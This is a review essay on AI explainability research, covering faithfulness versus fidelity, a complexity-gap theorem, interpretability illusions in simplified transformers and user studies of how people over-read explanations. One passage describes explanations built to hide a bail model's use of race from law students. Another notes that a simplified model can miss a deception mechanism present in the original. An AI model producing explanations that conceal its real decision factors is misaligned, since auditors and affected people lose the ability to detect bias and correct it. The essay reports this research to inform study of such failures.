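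Critics can object that rejected applicants and auditors need true beliefs about the model, however good its decisions are on average. Suppose a lender's officers and model together predict defaults extremely well. An applicant rejected because of her district still can't challenge the use of her district if her rejection letter gives her income as the reason. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know that the model uses the district, even if using it makes the predictions more accurate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), a study of parole decisions, warns that judging people and AI together by accuracy alone risks unfair outcomes.

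The conflict is sharpest over faithfulness, which Fok and Weld consider less important than verification for a single decision. If an AI guesses the exit of a maze and a separate program then draws a valid route to it, anyone can use the drawing to verify the exit. But an auditor who took the drawing as an account of how the AI chooses exits would be wrong. Fok and Weld accept this limit, restricting their theory to people deciding individual cases with an AI's advice and treating audits and the legal right to an explanation as separate uses.

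Defenders of the view can reply that contesting and auditing are also decisions, which researchers can test in the same way, and that true beliefs matter because people need them to act well. CERRE regards explainability as a way to improve human control and protect rights, "not a principle to be protected in its own right". A researcher could send notices to a group of applicants, some of whom the lender had rejected because of an error in their files, and count how many found the error and how many appealed without grounds. The credit notice that Shanklin and colleagues describe leaves out the applicant's heavy use of existing credit, so it would do badly on such a test if the file was wrong about that use.

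Auditors may not need an explanation. If they compared approval rates by district, they would find that the lender approves nobody from one district, whatever reasons it gives in its letters. But they would have to think of checking districts, and an applicant with a single letter can't make the comparison.

True beliefs about a model can also improve later decisions. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made repeated predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Explaining the AI's overall logic at the start helped them judge their own ability, and they then delegated more often and more effectively. So even someone who cares only about decisions has a reason to want faithful explanations for people who will use a model many times.

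The reply doesn't cover every case. An applicant in the district who earns 28,000 might have no grounds for appeal and no intention of applying again. Giving her a false reason wouldn't change any count of good and bad decisions, but many people would say the lender had wronged her. Anyone who agrees has to require faithfulness for its own sake, at least where a person is owed reasons.

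## Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong, and where

Rudin's premise that every simpler explanation is wrong somewhere is partly mathematical, and Shrisha Rao proves a version of it in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. The proof can't show which inputs an explanation gets wrong, or how many, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

### The complexity gap theorem

Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes a function. A function that approves every applicant has a very short program, while one whose answers follow no pattern needs a program about as long as a complete list of the answers. Rao defines an explanation as a function that takes the same inputs as the model and gives an output for each, as the imaginary lender's income rule does, so the measure applies to both the model and the explanation.

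Write *K*(*f*) for the complexity of the model and *K*(*g*) for that of the explanation. According to the theorem, if

*K*(*g*) < *K*(*f*) − *c*,

then *f* and *g* give different outputs for at least one input. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that *g* is this much simpler than *f* but gives the same output for every input.
2. Then *f* and *g* are the same function.
3. The shortest program for *g* therefore also computes *f*.
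4. So *K*(*f*) can't be larger than *K*(*g*), which contradicts the starting assumption.

The constant *c* accounts for the choice of programming language. Adding an interpreter of fixed length lets a program written in one language run in another, so switching languages changes a function's complexity by at most a fixed amount.

The theorem nearly restates the definition, because a perfect explanation would be a program for the model, and no such program can be shorter than the shortest one.

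Only a tiny fraction of possible models can have a short explanation that is perfect. Suppose a model reads ten yes-or-no facts about each applicant and approves or rejects. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible applicants, and the model can give either answer to each, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models. Suppose each explanation is a program of at most 200 bits, or about 25 characters of text. There is one program of length zero, two of length one, four of length two and so on, for a total of 2²⁰¹ − 1. Each program computes at most one function, so at most one model in 2⁸²³ (a number with 248 digits) has a perfect explanation that short.

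This count covers all possible models, and almost all of them give answers that follow no pattern. Engineers train models on data that have patterns, so the models in use may be far simpler than a typical possible model. A network with a million parameters could compute something that a few lines of code reproduce exactly. Nobody can check this in general, because no procedure computes the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary function.

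Rao also considers models whose answers are random, and claims that for inputs of *n* bits, nearly every such model differs on at least a quarter of inputs from any explanation shorter than about 2ⁿ − *n* bits, which is almost the length of the full list of answers. This claim is too strong, because a program about three quarters as long as the list could be wrong on at most an eighth of inputs. It would store three quarters of the answers and, for the rest, always give whichever answer is more common among them.

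The proof works for explanations up to about 18% of the list's length. Among random models with ten-bit inputs, fewer than one in ten billion has an explanation of up to 150 bits that matches it on three quarters of inputs. So a short explanation of a model with no pattern fails on a large share of inputs.

### What the theorem leaves open

The gap theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation differs from the model on at least one input, and that input might be an applicant who will never exist, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. If a model treats such impossible applicants in complicated ways, an explanation can ignore them and be much simpler than the model, yet still have 100% fidelity, because fidelity is measured only on cases that occur. When the output is a number, the difference can also be too small to matter, as when the explanation predicts a risk of 0.41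 and the model outputs 0.4100001.

Program length is also a poor guide to what people find difficult. Rao uses the limit on length to represent a person's available mental capacity. But a few lines of code can compute the digits of pi, and nobody can tell what the millionth digit is by reading them. A list of 500 postcodes where a bank refuses to lend is a long program if the postcodes follow no pattern, yet any applicant can look up her own.

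The theorem applies to surrogates, including rule lists, small decision trees and the weighted sums that LIME fits. It doesn't apply to many other common explanations. A feature ranking that puts income first and savings second doesn't give an output for any applicant, so it can't match or contradict the model's output, though it can still be unfaithful in other ways. A counterfactual makes a claim about only one changed application.

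Rao concludes that no regulation can at once allow unrestricted AI capabilities, require explanations that people can understand and demand negligible error. These goals do conflict if the explanation must be a short account of everything a complex model does. A regulator can avoid the conflict by asking only for a true statement about one decision.

### Explaining one case at a time

An explanation of a single decision only has to be accurate for that applicant and others like her. Rao proves that the best explanation of a given length is never less accurate in such a neighbourhood than over all inputs, because anything that is accurate everywhere is also accurate in the neighbourhood.

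The saving in length can be enormous. Rao considers models that output a score and change gradually, so that moving the input by some distance changes the score by at most *L* times that distance. To explain the whole model to within an error of δ, one can divide the possible inputs into a grid and give a single score for each cell. With *d* factors, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the grid needs about

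(*L*√*d* / 2δ)<sup>*d*</sup>

cells. If *L* is 1 and δ is 0.1, two factors need 64 cells and ten factors need about a trillion. Some models allow a much shorter description, but the method has to work for all of them.

A single number is enough to explain the scores close to one applicant's. Everyone within a distance of δ/*L* of her has a score within δ of hers, so "applicants like you score about 0.3" is accurate to within 0.1 for all of them. Rao states that local explanations also stay short for larger neighbourhoods, growing only with the logarithm of *Lr*/δ, where *r* is the radius. The proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes that a short program can return the right score for each part of the neighbourhood, and that program would need to store those scores or contain the model.

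A simple explanation can be accurate around one case without explaining anything. "Applicants like you score about 0.3" is accurate, but it gives the applicant no reason for her score. The result also covers only models whose output changes gradually. The lender's decision jumps from rejection to approval at an income of 30,000, so an applicant on 29,999 is rejected while very similar applicants are approved, and no single answer is right for all of them.

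A proof that good local explanations exist also does not mean that LIME or any other method will find them. In Burger's experiment, the surrogates fitted worst near the points they were meant to explain.

### Where a simplified model goes wrong

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) simplified small language models and compared them with the originals on familiar and unfamiliar data to see where the errors fell. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. Researchers would use such simplifications to work out how a network operates. Like a loan applicant, they would be relying on something simpler than the model and hoping that it holds for cases they haven't seen.

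The models learned from 200,000 sequences of brackets such as ([]{}), in which every closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The test was to predict closing brackets at least ten places after the brackets they match. To do this, a model has to track how deeply nested each position is and look back past the pairs that have already closed.

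A transformer determines which earlier symbols are relevant by comparing lists of numbers, one for each symbol. Researchers often compress these lists to a few dimensions to plot and interpret them. Friedman and colleagues worked out the compression from 1,000 training sequences, then ran the model with the compressed lists so that the simplified version made its own predictions.

With only four dimensions, the simplified version matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on sequences whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified version's predictions differed from it considerably. Someone who had studied only the simplified version would have expected the original to fail on new arrangements that it actually handled correctly.

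The compression kept broad features, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions between depths. The broad features were enough for the simpler, familiar sequences. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, an eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original model often handled correctly.

Simplifying can also make a model look better than it is. The original model spreads its attention over several earlier symbols, though most goes to one. Friedman and colleagues made a simplified version that gives all its attention to the top-scoring symbol. This version closely matched the original on new arrangements of brackets. But on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time, the simplified version did slightly better. The original often gave the most weight to the right bracket but also gave some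 to others, and the simplification removed that fault. An engineer who relied on the simplified version would overestimate the original, and testing on new arrangements wouldn't have revealed this.

They repeated the compression test on larger models trained on Java functions to predict the next character of code. The compressed versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java (p ≤ 0.005). The gap was widest for predictions that depend on an exact earlier symbol, such as repeating a variable's name. Compressing one component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But agreement was not clearly lower on Java functions with deeper nesting, perhaps because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

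The problem may arise partly because the researchers fitted the compression to familiar data, in which case fitting it to more varied data would help. But some features that matter for new cases may be only weakly represented in the network, and a method that keeps the strongest features would still drop them. All of these models were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time.

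### Follow-up work on unfamiliar data

Agreement on familiar data is weak evidence because very different rules can produce it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were valid. The training data fitted two rules. The first requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, while the second also requires proper nesting. The training data contained no strings like )(, which satisfy the first rule but not the second.

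Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. When Li and colleagues tested them on strings where the rules disagree, most models either counted brackets or checked nesting, while a small group went by whether the first bracket was an opening one. A counting model would therefore be a nearly perfect surrogate for a nesting model on familiar strings, but would give the opposite answer on nearly all the new ones.

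Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a model would follow from its attention patterns. Models whose attention tracked nesting violations on familiar strings usually followed the nesting rule on new ones. But for one common version of this pattern, disabling attention made the models follow the rule *more* accurately, so the pattern was interfering with the rule it predicted. Someone who cited the pattern as the cause of the models' answers would have been wrong, even though their predictions would have been good.

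Similar failures occur in larger language models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) studies circuits, which are small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on a task when researchers switch off the rest. In one task, a model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the full model. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a circuit for questions about the first object listed scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues call this score faithfulness, but it compares outputs, so it is closer to what other researchers call fidelity.

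They tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked for the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In some of the 86 pairs, this may be because one circuit contains the other.

A single circuit can also score well when the model uses several methods. When Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with additions, they found a single circuit that scored 0.92 on the additions and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone had scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the two tasks use different parts of the network. A researcher who saw only the high scores might conclude that the circuit was one mechanism.

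Errors can also build up as researchers simplify more of a model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes how well a simplified component reproduces the original from how well the whole model behaves once every component has been replaced. One popular type of replacement reproduced individual components reasonably well, but using it throughout the model caused a substantially larger departure from the original model than using replacements made from the model's own neurons.

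*DifFRACT* (2026) shows what such errors can look like. It swaps 32 components of an image generator for simpler ones and compares the pictures from the two versions. The simplified generator kept the composition, the placement of objects and the style, and most of its errors were in textures, small objects and sharp edges. It may be good enough for studying how the original generator arranges a scene, but not how it draws small details such as a wristwatch.

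One remedy is to refit the explanation to the new data. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, using tools that describe a language model's internal activity as a combination of learned features. They measured how much the model's prediction error changed when the tool's description replaced the real activity. For GPT-2, an early language model, on prompts meant to provoke false statements, refitting the tool cut this change from 0.047 to 0.001. For another model on recent web text, the change fell only from 0.0278 to 0.0269. Refitting took less than three seconds for either model and needed about 2,000 samples of activity on the new text. But an engineer has to know that the inputs have changed before collecting those samples.

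Another approach is to leave unstable parts out of the explanation from the start. *Certified Circuits* (2026) does this for image classifiers and finds that the resulting circuits change less when researchers derive them again from altered images, except on one set of unusual images.

These errors matter most when someone uses a simplified model to rule out a danger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, describes a researcher who searches a simplified model for signs of deception and finds none. Her search shows only that the simplified model contains no mechanism for deception that she could detect. The original may still be unsafe, because the simplification may have left out such a mechanism.

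### Perfect agreement with the wrong reasons

All these failures would show up in a test on the right cases, but sometimes the right cases never occur. In the example that Lakkaraju and Bastani use to prove that perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee faithfulness, two factors are always equal. Call the one that people find acceptable *x*₁ and the other *x*₂. The model is

*B*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 if *x*₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise,

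and the explanation is

*E*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 1 if *x*₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

The gap theorem doesn't apply here, because the explanation is no simpler than the model. The two are still different functions. They would give different outputs for someone with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1, but the data include no such person.

Race and gender seldom match another factor perfectly, so Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a second result for approximate matches. Suppose that the best explanation of a biased model disagrees with it on 1% of cases, and that a second model that doesn't use race could match the biased one on 99%, because other factors reveal race well enough. Suppose also that an explanation of the second model can leave out race and match that model just as well. Then some explanation of the biased model never mentions race and disagrees with it on at most 3% of cases. The 3% is the sum of 1% for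 the original explanation's disagreement, 1% for switching from the biased model to the second one, and 1% for switching back.

Postcodes, for example, can stand in for race. In a segregated city, an explanation based on where people live could match the predictions of a model based on race almost exactly. Its fidelity score would be high even though it uses the wrong feature, and testing it on a larger sample of the same population would not reveal the error.

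A better test, for anyone who can run the model, is to break the correlation by changing only the suspect factor in a real case and seeing whether the output changes. In the example above, changing *x*₂ while keeping *x*₁ fixed would show that the explanation is wrong. *Position* (2026) criticises explanations that researchers check only on the data that produced them, and similarly recommends tests on new data where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts fail. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to build such a check into the fitting of a simplified component, by penalising the component when its output responds to small changes differently from the original's.

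Researchers with access to a network's internal workings can alter the same intermediate quantity in the model and in the explanation, then check that the outputs still match. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) defends this test. It is stricter than comparing outputs, but it too depends on the cases that researchers choose. In the bracket experiments by Li and colleagues, disabling attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on new strings.

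### What the law students trusted

The bail experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani also compared several explanations of the same biased model, which helps show what the law students were reacting to. The researchers used records of about 32,000 defendants whom American state courts released on bail between 1990 and 2009. The task was to predict who would flee or commit another crime.

They recruited 47 law students, whom they describe as domain experts. Sixteen said they knew the bail process in depth, and the others had at least some familiarity with it. The students first marked which of 37 facts about each defendant a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while prior jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to use.

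The biased model did the opposite in both respects. It was a short set of rules that people could read directly, so the researchers could measure how far students would trust the model if they knew how it worked. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three explanations of it. They then answered yes or no to whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it, and gave their reasons.

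| What students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers calculated that students who saw the explanation in the bottom row were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model as those who saw the model itself. The exact ratio is unreliable because only one of the eleven students who saw the model itself trusted it (9.1%), and one more would have halved the ratio. But the difference in trust between the two rows that mention race and gender and the two that don't is large, and the students' written reasons are consistent with it. Trust was higher when the favoured factors were added (88% versus 70%), but in groups this small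 that difference could be due to chance.

Fidelity doesn't explain the pattern. All three explanations matched the model on at least 97% of test cases, and the one with the highest fidelity was trusted least. An analyst who chose by fidelity alone would have picked that one, and the students would have learned about the race and gender rules. But its lead was only 0.7 percentage points, and she might well have given that up for a shorter or more readable explanation.

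The students had a sensible objection to the model and would have raised it if their explanation had included race and gender, as the students who saw those features did. They had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but it didn't tell them that race was missing from their explanation.

The study doesn't show how often ordinary explanations hide a factor like race, because the researchers designed these explanations to mislead. But people can deliberately make explanation methods produce misleading results, so a company could hide a bias this way. The question about deployment was also hypothetical, and a court buying such a tool could ask for the model's error rates by race before deciding.

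The other six students could ask for different explanations of the same model, such as one that described its predictions separately by race and gender. Only one of them said they would trust the model. Six people are too few to establish that questioning a model protects against this kind of explanation, and these students already knew to ask about race and gender.

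## Whether people notice what is left out, and whether telling them helps

Lakkaraju and Bastani hid race from the law students on purpose, but honest explanations leave things out too. Gilpin and colleagues object to simplified accounts when people can't understand where those accounts fall short, so it matters whether readers notice what is missing. Long before anyone tested this with AI, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people notice such gaps.

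### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then used it to rate how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They then rated their understanding lower than before.

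People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) lists several suggested reasons. People who can name the parts of a system tend to assume they know how the parts work together. People also have no clear idea of what a complete explanation would contain, whereas anyone can tell whether they have named a capital. A feature importance chart may encourage the first mistake because it gives people a list of named parts.

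Researchers disagree about why the ratings fall. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which explaining how a zipper works also made people report knowing less about how snow forms. Writing an explanation may therefore make people more modest in general, without showing them a particular gap in their knowledge. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to learn about radio waves. On either account, a person's first rating is a poor guide to how much of the mechanism they know.

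In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) calls lay understanding "remarkably coarse" and says that most people overestimate how much they understand. He adds that scientists may not be so different.

### The same illusion with AI explanations

Chromik and colleagues tested whether people also overrate what they learn from explanations of an AI model. Their participants played private lenders on an imaginary website and looked at a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the default risk. The model combined 100 decision trees and used seven facts about each borrower. Each fact's cell was red if its SHAP score showed that it raised the estimate and blue if it lowered it, with stronger colours for larger effects. Participants could also view other requests or invent a borrower and see the model's estimate.

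Participants rated their understanding several times on a seven-point scale. Level 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, level 4 that they knew which facts mattered more, and level 7 that they knew how much each value counted and how the facts interacted. Defining the levels made people less likely to rate something else, such as how well they could use the table. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online by themselves.

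| Average rating after... | With a moderator | Online alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's self-ratings significantly. By the end, 72% of that group and 63% of the moderated group rated themselves lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Most of the test's eight questions asked participants which of five risk ranges the model would give a borrower. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

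Writing an explanation lowered the ratings significantly only in the moderated group, whose members spent about 11 minutes on it, compared with 7 in the online group. The exercise's effect seems to depend on how much effort people make, as it does with prompts that make people think before they see an AI's advice. Taking the test didn't lower the online group's ratings either. They fell only when participants saw their answers next to the model's, so asking people to reflect may not be enough to show them what they have missed.

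Chromik and colleagues didn't test participants before showing them the explanations, so they can't show that people learned nothing from them. Participants overrated their understanding, but they may still have understood the model better than before. Their answers were typically about one range away from the right one, which suggests a rough grasp of the model.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, which gives some idea of what went wrong. One decided that credit history affected the estimate independently of everything else, then found a borrower who did not fit this rule. Others remembered only part of the pattern, for example that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed that another fact, such as gender, also had an effect. Each borrower's scores add up neatly, so readers can't tell from one row of the table that the same fact may count differently in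 another.

Technical training doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes. Chromik and colleagues summarise *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur and colleagues, 2020) as finding that even data scientists took the charts from interpretability tools at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) reports that the study's participants typically didn't use the tools as the designers intended.

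Kaur's findings suggest that machine learning experts may still need training in the limits of a particular explanation method, but critics who compare simplified explanations to scientific models usually assume that experts can use such explanations safely.

### Reading too much into a true explanation

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) explained two models that people could read directly, a decision tree that used three facts about a person and a logistic regression that used seven. Both predicted the risk of a disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI). The explanations came straight from the models and were completely faithful, so any mistake had to come from how people read them. In the lending experiment, people might instead have gone wrong because the model was complicated and SHAP hid the complications.

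The 200 participants lived in the UK, and 79% said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each saw four explanations of one of the models:

- **Feature importance:** a bar chart of how much each factor matters to the model overall.
- **Decision surface:** a map of how one person's prediction changes as two factors vary and the others stay fixed.
- **Counterfactual:** a sentence giving the smallest change in glucose and BMI that would have moved one person from high risk to low risk, or the reverse.
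- **The model itself:** a diagram of the tree, or the regression equation with a table of its weights.

Each explanation concerned a different disease and a different person, to stop participants from carrying over what they had learned. Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer from it. Only the first could be judged true or false from the explanation. For the counterfactual, the second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven factors for that person. A counterfactual can't show this, because a factor can be very influential without being part of the smallest change.

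| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correct about what it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients in Xuan and colleagues' regression. Picking one of the three answers at random would have been right a third of the time, so with three of the four explanations people did worse than chance on questions about what was missing.

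People read the decision surface and the bar chart best and rated them easiest to understand, but they over-read both more often than the counterfactual. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading. The evidence for that ranking is limited. On what the explanations left out, only the counterfactual's results differed significantly from the rest, and people over-read the model itself about as often as the charts, although it was the hardest to understand. The second statement also differed between explanations, so some versions may have been trickier than others.

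The evidence is firmer that, with every type of explanation, people did significantly better on statements about what it showed than on statements about what it left out. Those who scored well on the first kind weren't significantly better at the second. Testing only whether people can read a chart will therefore miss much of what they misunderstand.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation gave enough information to judge the statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't. When it didn't, those who over-read the explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits. This reversal was significant for feature importance and for the model itself, but not for the other two explanations. The answer format may account for some of it, since anyone who chooses "cannot infer" is already admitting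 doubt. Baer and colleagues found that people couldn't rely on their own sense of confusion when explanations were flawed. Here, people couldn't rely on their confidence to tell when they were over-reading an explanation, even though the explanations were flawless.

One objection is that these were trick questions. "Cannot infer" was the right answer four times out of eight, but participants chose it fewer than twice on average, perhaps because they expected a quiz question to have an answer. Others may have relied on general knowledge. With the decision tree, one statement was that raising someone's BMI and age would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The bar chart shows how much each factor matters but not whether it raises or lowers the risk, though someone who knows a little about diabetes could make a sensible guess.

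Such guesses do little harm when a model's decisions match common sense, but they are more dangerous when the decisions don't, as with the imaginary lender that rejects people with good incomes because of their district. People need an explanation most in those cases, and general knowledge is least likely to help them.

More educated participants did better on both kinds of statement. A technical background helped people read what the explanations showed but had no significant effect on noticing what was missing, which fits Kaur's findings about data scientists. Participants rated the counterfactual as the least detailed of the four explanations, and they over-read it the least. An explanation that feels incomplete may make people more cautious, though this study wasn't designed to test that.

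### How people fill the gaps

To find out how people arrive at such conclusions, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi interviewed nine people without training in machine learning for *Explanation Navigator*. They asked about an applicant called Alex, who had requested a higher credit card limit and received a score of 31 from a neural network. Participants saw three explanations, one at a time: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows how Alex's score would change if one factor changed and the others stayed the same.

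For each explanation, the researchers asked which three factors had affected the score most, whether a factor's current value had helped or hurt, whether raising it would raise the score, and what Alex could change to reach 50. No single explanation answers all four questions.

The participants generally read correctly what each explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely said so. They made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that:

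- With the SHAP chart, four people took the size and sign of a factor's score as showing what would happen if the factor changed. One reasoned that the factors that had counted against Alex must be too low. But a factor can also count against someone because it is too high.
- With the counterfactual, seven people assumed that the factors in the smallest change were the most important ones.
- With the ICE curves, all nine judged importance by the slope or shape of the curve, and all nine assumed that the curves would hold for other applicants.

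The imaginary lender shows how badly the last two assumptions can go wrong. An applicant in the district who earns 28,000 has a flat income curve, because the lender would reject her whatever she earned. Changing only her address makes no difference either, because her income is too low. If she judged importance by steepness, she would conclude that neither factor mattered, although either one was enough to get her rejected. If she then told a friend outside the district that income doesn't matter to this lender, she would misinform the friend too.

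The researchers call such explanations leaky, a term borrowed from software engineering. An explanation stays simple by leaving out details of how it works, but people need some of those details to know what they can conclude from it. An explanation that is adequate for one question can be leaky for another.

Giving people more explanations didn't reliably help. In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations together, so the answer to every question was somewhere on the screen. Many chose a favourite and used it for every question. One person had used the ICE curves to judge importance, noticed that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

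In the last stage, a chatbot answered participants' questions by showing them a suitable explanation. Several still kept their original misreading because the chatbot never told them what was wrong with it. Nine interviews are too few to establish how common this is, but they are a reason for caution about Weld and Bansal's proposal to let people ask follow-up questions, since a person can get a correct answer to a follow-up and still misread the first explanation.

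### Telling people about the limits

Research on teaching has found that students are more likely to give up a misconception if a text identifies it, explains why it is wrong and offers a better account, rather than only presenting the correct information. The researchers therefore built a second chatbot, which first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why and shows an explanation that can. A language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but it works from a written list of each explanation method's limits, and separate software calculates the explanations.

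In an online test of the chatbot, 316 people saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves. One group received only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Another could also question a reduced version of the chatbot that explained the limits but didn't offer a second explanation. The last group used the full version. Everyone with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each of two practice applicants.

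Everyone then took a test on two new applicants without using the chatbot. All ten questions offered the option "cannot tell from this explanation", which was the right answer to six of them.

| | Explanation and short note | Chatbot that explains the limits | Chatbot that also adds a second explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP: recognised what it can't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE: recognised what it can't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
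| SHAP: correct on what it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Explaining the limits raised recognition by 21.0 percentage points for SHAP and 17.9 for ICE. Adding a second explanation raised it by a further 16.0 points for SHAP and 26.3 for ICE. Accuracy on the answerable questions also rose, whereas it should have fallen if the chatbots had only taught people to choose "cannot tell" more often.

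A second explanation teaches people about the limits of the first, and the researchers suggest that this is because the two contrast. Someone who has just seen importance scores has a concrete reason to think that an ICE curve shows something else. People who are only told the limits also still lack the answer they wanted, so they may be tempted to keep looking for it in the explanation they have.

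The experiment leaves some doubt about what produced the improvement. No group received the second explanation without a statement of the limits, so only the interviews suggest that the statement is necessary. People with a chatbot also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and may have benefited from the extra practice. The chatbot's list of limits included misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered similar ones, so participants may have learned those particular limits without getting better at spotting new ones.

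People who had used the full version of the chatbot still gave unfounded answers to about two of the six questions that their explanation couldn't answer, compared with between four and five for people who had no chatbot. Everyone took the test straight after the practice, with "cannot tell" offered as an answer to every question. A loan applicant with a letter gets no practice and no such hint, so she would probably do worse.

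People probably also read too much into explanations when no researcher is asking them awkward questions. When participants asked the chatbots their own questions, about three quarters of the questions went beyond what the explanation on the screen could answer. This figure is approximate because a language model classified the questions, but it suggests that people routinely want more from an explanation than it contains.

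The participants' ratings give companies an incentive not to mention limits. People who were told only about the limits of the SHAP chart rated it as less detailed than did people who got the chart with a short note, and adding a second explanation removed the difference. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand didn't change significantly, even though recognition of their limits more than doubled with the full chatbot. Herman warned that choosing explanations by their ratings would favour persuasive ones. A company that did this could drop an honest statement of limits because users rated the chart lower with it, and the ease ratings wouldn't show that users had become less aware of the limits.

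### Giving ranges instead of single values

A designer can also show some of an explanation's limits in the explanation itself. An ordinary counterfactual describes a single alternative, such as getting the loan with an income of 30,000, so people have to guess whether 32,000 would work too. An interval counterfactual gives a lower and upper bound for each factor, and the alternative outcome is meant to hold anywhere between them.

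In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) tested this with 236 people who estimated Dutch house prices with an AI's help. Each person received either interval counterfactuals, ordinary counterfactuals, SHAP scores or no explanation. The counterfactuals described how a house would have to differ for the AI to value it at 50,000 less.

The experiment had three parts. In the first, people saw the AI's estimate and any explanation they were given for 20 houses, then guessed each house's true price. People with intervals were significantly more accurate than those with no explanation, by about 0.16 standard deviations on the researchers' adjusted scale. In the second, people saw another 20 houses without the AI's estimate and guessed both the true price and what the AI would predict. No group did significantly better than any other. In the third, people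 chose whether to use the AI's estimate or their own for each of 30 houses, and accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a gift card. People with intervals chose the AI significantly more often than people with no explanation, though not on the houses for which the researchers had hidden three of the ten facts.

Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals improve both understanding and "demonstrated trust", meaning trust that people show by what they do. Their evidence on understanding supports a narrower claim, that intervals improved people's decisions. People made better estimates with intervals, but they had the AI's answer and the explanation in front of them at the time. The intervals didn't help people predict the AI, which is a more direct test of comprehension.

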